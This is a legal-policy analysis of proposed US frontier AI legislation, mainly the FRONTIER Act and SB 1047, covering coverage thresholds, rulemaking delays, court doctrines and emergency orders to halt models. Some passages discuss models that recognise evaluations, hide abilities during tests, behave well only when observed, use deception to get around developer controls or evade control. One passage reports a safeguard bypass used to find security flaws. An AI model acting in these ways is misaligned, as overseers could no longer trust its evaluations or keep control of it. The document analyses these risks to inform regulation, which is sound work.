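Drafters have a reason to let officials raise the figure but not lower it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), uses the rule of thumb that a given sum of money buys about twice as much computing every two years. A run of 10²⁶ operations that costs $100 million now would cost $50 million in two years, $25 million in four and about $3 million in ten. A fixed threshold would therefore bring midsize firms, and eventually universities, under a law written for the largest laboratories. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, described the bill as focusing on a "handful of companies," according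 to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An upward-only power fits that focus, because small firms know that officials cannot bring them under the law by lowering the figure.

The US government has had this problem before with supercomputers. In 1991 it restricted exports of machines that could do more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers caught up, it raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit would have worked, yet officials kept this measure until 2006. LawAI calls this misspecification, meaning that the proxy a rule uses no longer serves the rule's purpose.

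Raising the threshold made sense for supercomputers because the export controls were meant to deny rivals machines they couldn't buy elsewhere. Once rivals could buy them elsewhere, the controls only hurt American sellers. But a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become harmless when training gets cheaper. A threshold meant to cover a fixed level of danger therefore has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If the purpose is instead to cover the newest and least understood models, the threshold has to rise with the compute used at the frontier. People who favor this second purpose can also argue that society has had time to adapt to abilities that are already common.

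Section 3(f) requires the Under Secretary to set the figures so that they cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute figure, but the same section forbids lowering it.

Some definitions stay current without a new rulemaking. An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so the capability level stays fixed while the compute needed to reach it falls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a capability level that moves, counting a model or system as frontier AI if its benchmark results are at most a year behind the best available. But developers can't be sure until training ends whether such a definition covers their model, and somebody has to choose the benchmarks.

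### Conditional rules

A conditional rule, or if-then commitment, imposes a duty when the event that would justify it occurs. Winter and Bullock recommend such rules as one way to keep regulation flexible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the voluntary versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already published, in which certain capabilities call for stronger security and tighter controls on release.

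A hypothetical rule might apply when a model makes people without biology training significantly more successful at the steps of producing a dangerous pathogen. The developer would then have to protect the model's weights against theft by foreign governments and hold back public access until outside experts have failed to break its safeguards. The trigger is the increase in success, which could be measured in a trial where one group of volunteers has the model and another has only a search engine. The rule would also need to specify who certifies that the trigger has occurred, which this example leaves out.

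A rule that takes effect only when models reach a set capability lets people who disagree about the risk agree on a text. Someone who thinks models will never reach that capability gives up nothing by signing, and someone who expects it next year gets the duty in writing. The disagreement then shifts to how the capability is measured, where a small change can decide the result. In a trial with 20 volunteers in each group, for example, only a very large effect would be statistically significant, so a company could run the trial honestly and still fail to detect that its model helps people.

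Developers report that their newest models often notice when they may be in an evaluation. A capability trigger would not fire if a model hid the ability during testing, and a behavior trigger would not fire if a model behaved well only when observed. Evaluators can try to uncover hidden abilities by training the model directly on the task, which makes it harder for the model to hold back. To detect bad behavior that tests miss, drafters can use evidence from outside the laboratory, such as incidents among real users, although this evidence arrives only after the model is in use.

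The U.S. House of Representatives bill shows how awkward this is to draft. Developers would have to treat a model's deception as a critical safety incident if the model used it to get around their controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exception is sensible, because otherwise every test that elicited such deception would produce an incident. But if a model can recognize tests, its good behavior in these evaluations proves little, and any bad behavior in them is still exempt.

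Under the same bill, a large developer would choose its own risk thresholds, assess its models against them, and decide whether to release the models. It would have to publish and follow this framework, and Commerce would set minimum requirements for the contents. An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass. The developer would also pick the auditor and could pay it. Organizations licensed by Commerce would also assess the largest developers. These organizations would lose their licenses if models they had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This would give them a reason to be strict that an ordinary auditor doesn't have.

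Self-grading also affects how hard a company looks for dangerous properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding such a property brings a company under the law, companies will avoid looking for it, and the public currently depends on them to look. One answer is to use two steps, in which a crude measure makes testing compulsory and the test results determine what else the developer must do. Bommasani and colleagues think that compute, if legislators use it at all, may work best as a simple first filter that picks out developers for closer scrutiny. With compulsory testing, a company could no longer avoid the stricter duties by not testing, although it could still test badly. The legislature could partly address this by applying those duties after a deadline unless the developer has shown that the trigger has not occurred.

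Many proposed duties begin when a developer releases a model. But a company could keep its best model to itself and use it to do research on the next model or, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, to trade on financial markets. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so purely internal use isn't deployment. The developer's framework must describe how it decides whether to use a model internally, but the developer still makes that decision itself.

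SB 1047 was stricter on this point. A developer would have had to assess a model before using it for anything beyond training or evaluating that model, such as trading or, probably, work on a successor. Before training began, the developer would also have needed the ability to shut the model down. A regulator would still have had trouble finding out about violations, since only the company's staff would see them, so the trigger relied partly on the bill's whistleblower protections. Congress has become more interested in what happens before release. In August 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

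### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the few companies that build the most advanced models instead of trying to identify which models are dangerous. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Once a company is covered, the law can address all of its work, including models below any compute threshold.

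One argument for regulating AI companies rather than individual models is that many of the risks don't come from a single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to prevent both. Hundreds of small models working together may also be more dangerous than one large model, even if each is below the threshold. American law regulates banks and insurers as companies, since their products change quickly and a failure in the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates medicines individually, because a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually get more dangerous when something goes wrong at the company.

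A spending threshold is easier for a generalist legislator to understand than a compute threshold, and it should need updating less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. A startup spending far less than $1 billion doesn't have to hire a lawyer to find out whether the law applies to it.

Bommasani and colleagues are skeptical of thresholds based on a developer's general size. They too cite DeepSeek, a small company that built an influential model, and add that some leading AI companies are small by ordinary measures such as headcount, while a huge firm in another industry might come under the law just for experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, solves the problem of the huge firm but not that of DeepSeek. DeepSeek's total spending was certainly many times the $6 million in the headlines, so a company-wide test would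 come closer to covering it than SB 1047's did, but it probably still spent less than $1 billion a year.

Companies could also avoid a spending threshold by dividing their research among subsidiaries that each stay below it, which is why the FRONTIER Act adds affiliates together and SB 1047 instructed courts to ignore corporate structures set up to avoid liability. Accountants would have to decide how much of the cost of a cloud company's new data center counts as AI research. A firm that downloads an openly released model and strips out its safeguards spends almost nothing, so a law based on company spending wouldn't cover it.

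The FRONTIER Act combines the approaches. Its main duties fall on a "large frontier developer," which must have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations and, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The heaviest tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Each extra condition protects more small firms but also leaves another gap in coverage. A laboratory with no revenue could spend $5 billion of its investors' money on a very powerful model and stay outside both tiers.

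Spending thresholds have the efficiency problem too. LawAI reports that the cost of training a basic image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. If the cost of frontier capabilities fell at that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today could be matched for $5 million in four years. The leading companies would probably still be above the threshold, since so far they have put their savings into larger training runs. But a company that only reproduced the 2026 frontier in 2030 would be far below the threshold, and a regulator could reach it only with a power like the European Commission's to designate individual models.

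## Delegated rulemaking: how fast it runs and what courts allow

An agency that wants to amend a control list, change a coverage threshold or specify a duty the statute left open has to make a rule. In the United States, this delegated rulemaking usually goes through notice and comment under section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Delegating saves the legislature time, but the agency still needs time to write the rule, and a court can strike it down years later.

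### From statute to binding rule

Agency staff start by drafting a proposal and, for larger rules, estimating its costs and benefits. No general law limits how long this takes. If the proposal is significant, it goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that can ask for changes. A 1993 executive order gives OIRA 90 days to review it, with extensions. The agency then publishes the proposal and takes comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. It has to answer significant comments, revise the text and send it back to OIRA, which gets another 90 days. Most rules can take effect 30 days after publication, but a rule with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more normally has to wait 60 days.

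The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, with the slowest taking nearly 14. GAO chose these rules as case studies, so the average doesn't represent all federal rules, many of which are routine and finish much sooner. Safety rules can take longer. In 2012 GAO found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had taken more than seven years on average to issue a significant workplace standard. White House review is usually a small part of the total, but it can lengthen without any change in the law. It averaged 50 days from 1994 to 2011 and 140 days in the first half of 2013.

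The closest precedent for AI incident reporting is a cybersecurity law from March 2022. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious hacks within 72 hours, but only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has issued a final rule. Congress gave the agency two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it. The agency proposed it about on time, but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and postponed it to May 2026, more than four years after the law passed.

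Anyone harmed by a final rule can sue, and a court can suspend the rule during the case. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon emissions from power plants, in October 2015. The Supreme Court suspended the plan four months later and ruled against the EPA's approach in June 2022, and the plan never took effect. Companies can also challenge old rules. Under *Corner Post* (2024), the usual six-year limit on suing starts when a rule first injures the plaintiff, so an AI company founded in 2035 could challenge a rule from 2027.

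### Faster routes and their price

An agency can skip the proposal if it finds, for "good cause," that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It then issues an interim final rule, as the CDC did in 2021 for the modified SARS viruses. GAO found that agencies published about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without a proposal. It also examined 77 major rules on which agencies had asked for comments after publication, and found that they never responded to the comments on 26 of them.

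Courts read the exception narrowly. In 2014 a federal appeals court rejected an emergency rule from the Federal Communications Commission because the agency said a subsidy fund was about to run short but hadn't shown when the money would run out. An AI regulator would need similar evidence, which is scarce when a risk is new.

Congress can also exempt a whole subject from notice and comment, as it did for most export controls. This helps explain why the Bureau of Industry and Security could change its chip limits so often. Congress did require a comment period for Section 1758, the stalled provision on emerging technologies. That requirement only partly explains the delay, but the speed of chip controls is still a poor guide to how fast an AI agency would move under section 553.

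Statutory deadlines speed up rulemaking less than their wording suggests. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which rewrote financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, set hundreds of deadlines. Five years later, agencies had issued final rules for only about 70% of the deadlines that had passed. An agency that misses a deadline normally keeps its power to issue the rule. Someone with standing can ask a court to order the agency to act, and judges usually respond by setting a new schedule, but they can't tell the agency what the rule should contain.

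A few statutes specify what happens if the agency is late, in provisions lawyers call hammers. A 1984 hazardous-waste law automatically banned various kinds of dumping unless the EPA had ruled on them by set dates. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made the Food and Drug Administration's proposed rules final if it missed its deadline. Hammers change the incentives of companies as well as officials, since a company that expects a harsh default has a reason to want the agency to finish its rule.

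### How much Congress may hand over

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give that power away. In practice, the Supreme Court asks only whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the doctrine remarkably lax, since the Court has used it to strike down only two statutes, both in 1935.

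*Touby v. United States* (1991) bears directly on control lists. A man convicted of making a drug that the Drug Enforcement Administration had temporarily listed argued that Congress couldn't let an official create crimes this way. The Court unanimously upheld the power. Congress had limited it to imminent hazards and told the official what to consider, and the Court found those limits sufficient even though violators could go to prison.

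In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the financing of a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and the FCC decides how much, with no numerical cap in the statute. A statute that delegates power to an agency must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority, and the Court found that this one did. It required the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, which the Court read as both a minimum and a maximum, and it restricted the subsidies to essential, affordable and widely used services.

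Two parts of the ruling matter for an extensible framework. Congress had called universal service an "evolving" level of service that the FCC would redefine as technology changed, and the challengers said this let the agency define its own job. The Court disagreed, because the criteria for choosing services stayed fixed even if the services changed. It also rejected the argument that the FCC had handed its power to a private company that prepared the financial projections, because the company only advised and the FCC made the final decision. A law that relies on private auditors similarly needs to keep them in an advisory role and leave final decisions to the agency.

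The majority's reasoning is less reassuring for drafters than the result. Justice Elena Kagan showed that the FCC's power had limits by reading it narrowly. *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*, from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposes broad delegation, notes that she relied on the Court's new approach to agency interpretation. Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but stressed that the acceptable degree of discretion depends on how much power Congress has granted. *Notice & Comment*, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, predicts that lower courts will develop this point. By Kavanaugh's reasoning, a power to halt the most valuable products in the economy would need tighter criteria than a power to set the format of a report.

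According to SCOTUSblog, Kavanaugh also left open whether the answer would differ for independent agencies, whose leaders the president could not then freely dismiss. That question may matter less now. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute essay, notes that the Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026. Congress can no longer count on those protections to insulate an AI regulator from the White House.

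### Powers that Congress has to name

A vague delegation may be constitutional and still give the agency little power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned the Clean Power Plan. The Clean Air Act told the EPA to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction," which the agency had for decades taken to mean cleaner equipment at each plant. The plan instead set limits that assumed electricity generation would shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court held that the phrase, which appears in a little-used section of the Act, did not clearly authorize such limits.

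The major questions doctrine came up again in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets a president "regulate" imports. On 20 February, the Court held that "regulate" does not authorize tariffs, based on the word's meaning and context (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (Reason, 2026). Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result without the doctrine, so six justices agreed that a general verb did not grant such a large power, but they gave different reasons.

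The most important limit on an empty framework is that courts may not read a broad grant of authority to include a major power Congress never mentioned. Suppose Congress told an agency to make "such rules as are necessary for the safety of frontier models." This would probably pass the intelligible-principle test, since the Court has accepted phrases about as broad. But if the agency required a license before any company could train a large model, companies would argue that Congress had never mentioned licenses, and they would have a good chance of winning. A bill that says "the agency may require approval before release if it finds the following" is much safer, even if the agency doesn't use the power for ten years.

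### Who decides what the words mean

After the Supreme Court decided *Chevron* in 1984, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. An agency could therefore apply ambiguous wording in an old statute to new technology, and later change its interpretation. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best.

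Congress can still give an agency discretion by writing it into the statute. The Court in *Loper Bright* mentioned statutes that tell an agency to define a term, or that use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable." A judge then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that grant and explained its reasoning. If a bill covers "dangerous models" and says nothing more, judges get to define danger. Congress can leave most of that decision to the agency by telling it to issue criteria for danger within stated limits.

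Later rulings have both helped and hurt regulators. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's factual and technical choices in environmental reviews. That should help a regulator defend its choice of tests. The next month, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, it held that trial judges in civil enforcement cases are generally not bound by an agency's reading of a statute unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. A developer facing a fine could dispute the regulator's interpretation years after the rule came out, and judges might reach different answers.

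### Essential elements and Henry VIII

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopt delegated acts, but only to supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements." The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. It can also give the European Parliament or the Council the right to block an act or revoke the power. The AI Act grants its delegated powers for five years from August 2024, after which they renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

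European judges have enforced this limit more recently than American judges have enforced theirs. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled sea patrol rules that the Council had adopted under a delegated power. The rules let border guards stop, search and divert ships, and the court held that choices affecting people's rights this seriously are political and belong in legislation. The Council has also used its right to object, rejecting in March 2019 a list of 23 countries that the Commission considered money-laundering risks.

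The AI Act shows what its drafters thought was essential. The Commission can amend the high-risk list and the compute figure, but any change to the practices that Article 5 prohibits outright, such as social scoring, needs a new act. The Commission must review those prohibitions every year.

Parliament can give British ministers a "Henry VIII power," named after the king's 1539 statute on proclamations, to amend an act of Parliament by regulation. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets ministers amend its schedule of priority offences, which online platforms must work hardest to prevent. In 2024 ministers used this power to add the sharing of intimate images without consent. Parliament can approve or reject such regulations but can almost never amend them, and the House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. Courts are a stronger check. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court struck down a regulation that would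 have denied civil legal aid to people who failed a residence test. The court held that the minister could change who was eligible based on kinds of need, but could not exclude people for an unrelated reason.

The United States has the same device under other names. The Controlled Substances Act contains drug schedules, and the attorney general changes them by rule. The power in the FRONTIER Act to raise the figures in its definitions works the same way.

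### Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 3 of the July 2026 U.S. House bill contains its rulemaking powers, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office calls "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority." A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to finish three sets of rules, each under section 553.

| Rules due in 180 days | Main contents | If they are late |
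|---|---|---|
| 3(b): minimum requirements for safety frameworks | Every topic that section 4(a) lists, such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and incident response | Large developers must still publish frameworks after one year |
| 3(c): licensing of verification organizations | Independence from the industry, applications, minimum requirements for assessments, grounds for revoking a license | Nobody can get a license, so the largest developers don't have to hire a verifier |
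| 3(d): criteria for a "substantial" change to a model and a "material" change to a framework | The criteria | Developers judge their own changes |

The first two rows differ because the drafters wrote the start dates differently. The duty to publish a framework begins on a date in the statute, but the duty to hire a verification organization begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take the work, and never begins if the Under Secretary licenses none. If the rules take two years and the first license another six months, the largest developers have until three and a half years after enactment to hire a verifier.

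Some of the Act's other rulemaking powers have no deadline. A developer's incident report must give the date, the reason the incident counts and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary may ask for more by regulation, but doesn't have to. Under section 3(e), the Under Secretary also "may" issue regulations setting the procedure by which state attorneys general opt in to receive reports. Only those who have opted in under these regulations can sue developers under the Act, so an Under Secretary who never wrote them might keep the states out of enforcement.

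A 180-day deadline may be too short. The two ordinary White House reviews and a 60-day comment period can take 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rules. If OIRA, the White House office that does the reviews, took 30 days for each and the public got 30 days to comment, 90 days would remain to draft three sets of rules, read the comments and answer them.

An established agency can work that fast. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law in July 2002 and gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 180 days to write rules on auditor independence, much the same subject as section 3(c). The SEC adopted them in January 2003. But the SEC had regulated auditors for decades, and its rules didn't go through White House review.

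*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026) points out that the Under Secretary's office exists only in a line of the definitions section, with no appropriation and no special hiring authority. A June draft had assigned most of the work to the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year for three years and power to pay technical experts above the civil-service scale. President Trump's January 2025 order is another obstacle, because it tells agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. National-security rules are exempt, but the White House would have to agree that the Act's rules qualify.

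The Under Secretary would probably miss all three deadlines, and the licensing rules would more likely take a year and a half to two years. An interim final rule might save some time. Courts have sometimes accepted a tight deadline for complicated rules as good cause under Section 553's good-cause exception, but they have also said that a deadline alone isn't enough. Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence authorizing interim final rules, and it would also have to fund the office.

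The yearly review of the framework requirements has the same problem, because each update needs its own proposal, comments and White House reviews. If that takes a year or more, the Under Secretary will start the next review before the last update takes effect.

### Would it survive in court?

A nondelegation challenge would almost certainly fail. Section 3 identifies the subject of each rulemaking and lists most of the contents. The standard for licensing verifiers is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Officials would have to weigh benefits like faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death, and no formula will settle that. But the Supreme Court has accepted "public interest" as a standard, and in 2001 it upheld air-quality limits set at whatever level is "requisite to protect the public health." A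 challenge to a particular decision, arguing that the Under Secretary weighed the benefits and risks badly or didn't explain the weighing, would be more likely to succeed.

The Under Secretary's appointment should also survive a court challenge. Other under secretaries of commerce need Senate confirmation, but the Constitution lets Congress authorize department heads to appoint lesser officers without it. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025), the Court upheld such appointments to a panel of medical experts because a cabinet secretary could remove its members and review their decisions. The Secretary of Commerce would need similar control over the Under Secretary, and the bill doesn't explicitly provide it for rulemaking.

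The verification organizations raise the private-delegation problem from the FCC case. In the July text, they assess and recommend, and the developer must respond in writing but isn't fined for declining the advice, which keeps their role within what courts allow. But Section 3(c) also requires rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action." If those rules made a private verifier's recommendation binding with no appeal to the Under Secretary, a developer would have a serious private-delegation argument.

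The bill's penalties have a less obvious defect. Section 4(a) lists what a developer's framework must satisfy without mentioning the rules under section 3(b), and the bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for violating "this section," meaning section 4. A developer whose framework covered every item on the list but fell short of the Under Secretary's stricter version could argue that it owed nothing. The sponsors' summary says that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements in section 3, but the summary isn't law. Before *Loper Bright*, a court might have accepted the agency's contrary reading, but now a judge would choose the best reading. Adding the words "and the regulations under section 3(b)" would fix the defect.

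Trahan released an updated section-by-section summary on 19 November 2026, with the bill text still to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The main change for rulemaking is indirect, because the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force, whereas the July text would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. A missed federal deadline would then do less damage, since developers would still have duties under state law. The defects in section 3 depend on exact wording, so a summary can't show whether the sponsors have fixed them.

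### Rules, principles and what belongs in the statute

Even with a sound delegation, someone has to decide how specific the duties should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) compares writing them as principles and as rules. A principle might require that frontier systems be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who doesn't yet know which behavior to require.

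For frontier AI, they recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside parties closely watch how developers comply, urgently building regulatory capacity, and moving toward rules as knowledge improves. They assume, among other things, that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them but lack the right incentives, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than prescribing them, and that developers can tolerate the uncertainty. They say a more rules-heavy approach might be better if one rejects these assumptions.

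For the FRONTIER Act, the assumption that the regulator can judge companies' practices is doubtful. Judging whether a company is "safe" takes people who could nearly do the company's safety work themselves, and the bill provides no money to hire them. An underfunded office can still check whether a company ran a listed test. So although the office's lack of knowledge is a reason to start with principles, its lack of money is a reason to start with rules. The bill's solution is to have private experts at verification organizations supply the judgment, but that depends on the slowest of the three rulemakings.

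In the United States, judges now decide what a bare principle in a statute means, and a company facing heavy fines can object that it had no fair notice of what the principle required. A principle works better when the statute also tells the agency to turn it into rules by a set date and provides a default in case the agency fails to do so.

On these terms, a legislature can safely leave most technical content to an agency, including test methods, reporting formats, the criteria for a substantial modification, and list entries or thresholds within a range the legislature has set. This material changes fastest, and courts are most willing to defer on it. The statute itself needs to state the purpose, the outer limits of who is covered, the penalties, the start dates and every major power the agency might ever use, including any power to license models or stop their release.

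Deciding how much risk society will accept is partly a job for the legislature and partly one for officials. Officials will have to apply the standard case by case, but a legislature that says nothing about it leaves them the main political choice. The FRONTIER Act at least sets a test, weighing benefits against catastrophic risk, that voters can dispute.

A bill is harder to pass if it names the major powers it gives an agency. Opponents can attack a clause that allows licensing, while "such rules as are necessary" attracts less attention and may get through a divided committee. But courts probably wouldn't accept the vaguer clause as authority for a licensing system, so supporters of licensing would have to go back to Congress and argue for it anyway.

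## Emergency orders to halt or restrict an AI model

Even a fast rulemaking takes months. For dangers that might arrive sooner, a legislature can let an official issue an emergency order. This is a binding, time-limited command that skips the ordinary procedure because harm seems imminent. The AI proposals of 2026 would let officials stop a company from training, releasing or using a model. Some other emergency powers loosen rules, as when the Food and Drug Administration lets doctors use an unapproved medicine during an epidemic.

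Drafters of such a power must decide what an official has to find before acting (the trigger), who makes the decision, what an order can cover, how long it lasts, how the official can renew it, and who reviews it. These choices affect each other. For example, a loose trigger does less damage if an order lapses after two weeks. Even a strict trigger gives little protection if no court can check whether the official met it.

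### The order of June 2026

The US government has already used a law written for exports to halt a frontier model. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an "is-informed letter" to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Such a letter requires one company to get a license for a particular item, without changing the published rules. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this one covered access to the Mythos and Fable models by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's employees. Roll Call reported that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find security flaws and learn how to exploit them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone, in the same week that it had released Fable widely (KIRO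 7's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026)). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the German broadcaster DW, which also reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). The government had not disclosed the order when lawyers began to analyze it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Congress has exempted export control decisions from the usual kind of lawsuit against an agency, which leaves a company mainly with constitutional claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration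 regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on criteria it hasn't specified.

A new emergency law would replace or supplement a power that officials already use, and could leave them with less power than they have now.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." The power covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the Act's compute threshold, regardless of revenue.

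The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
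- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage, and neither does harm from lawful federal activity.

Both figures measure how bad the harm would be. The bill's only standard for how likely it must be is "foreseeable and material." It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," so a risk can qualify even if the harm is years away. If a model available today has a small chance of helping someone release a pathogen in three years, a Secretary could call that risk imminent. Judges would probably resist a reading that makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Drafters could settle the question by borrowing from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which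 describes an imminent danger as one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it.

A warning may come from one of the private verification organizations that the largest developers must hire. If a verifier concludes that a client's model falls short of acceptable risk mitigation in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can decline to act on a referral or act without one. Section 8 has no start date of its own, so the Secretary would have this power from enactment, but the first verifiers might not begin work for two or three years. Until then the Secretary would depend on incident reports, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

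The Secretary must start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the risk is too imminent to do so. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The timeline below assumes that the verifier uses its full 72 hours, the Secretary acts on the day of the referral, and each later step takes as long as the bill allows.

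| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| −3 | Verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 0 | Verifier refers the matter; Secretary serves a provisional order |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | Provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
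| 135 | Final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 225 | First renewal lapses |

A developer can shorten this by applying for a hearing on the first day. The Secretary must then decide by day 30, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision unless a final order replaces it. If the developer doesn't apply at all, the Secretary can issue a final order as soon as the ten days end.

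A final order requires a full written finding with facts and reasons. The finding must include a technical assessment only if Commerce has published methods for judging such risks, and the assessment must apply those methods. This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any.

Every order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. The developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but does not have to publish provisional ones.

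The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals or require a permanent rule to follow. The DEA, by contrast, can't keep extending a temporary drug listing.

### Burden of proof, courts and the only federal route

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase. In the federal contracting rules for suspending a contractor, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not." The Secretary also holds the hearing or picks the person who does.

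Until there is a final order, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional claims. After that, the developer can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days but has no deadline for a ruling. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court pauses it. The court can set aside or even pause the order only if the developer shows that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Normally, a court can pause an agency's action if the challenger shows, among other things, that it will probably win.

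If the Secretary never turns a provisional order into a final one, the developer may never get a ruling on whether the evidence justified it. The Secretary can't repeat the order on the same facts, so the developer's loss is limited to 45 days. But the June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and under section 8 they could have begun and ended before any judge reviewed them.

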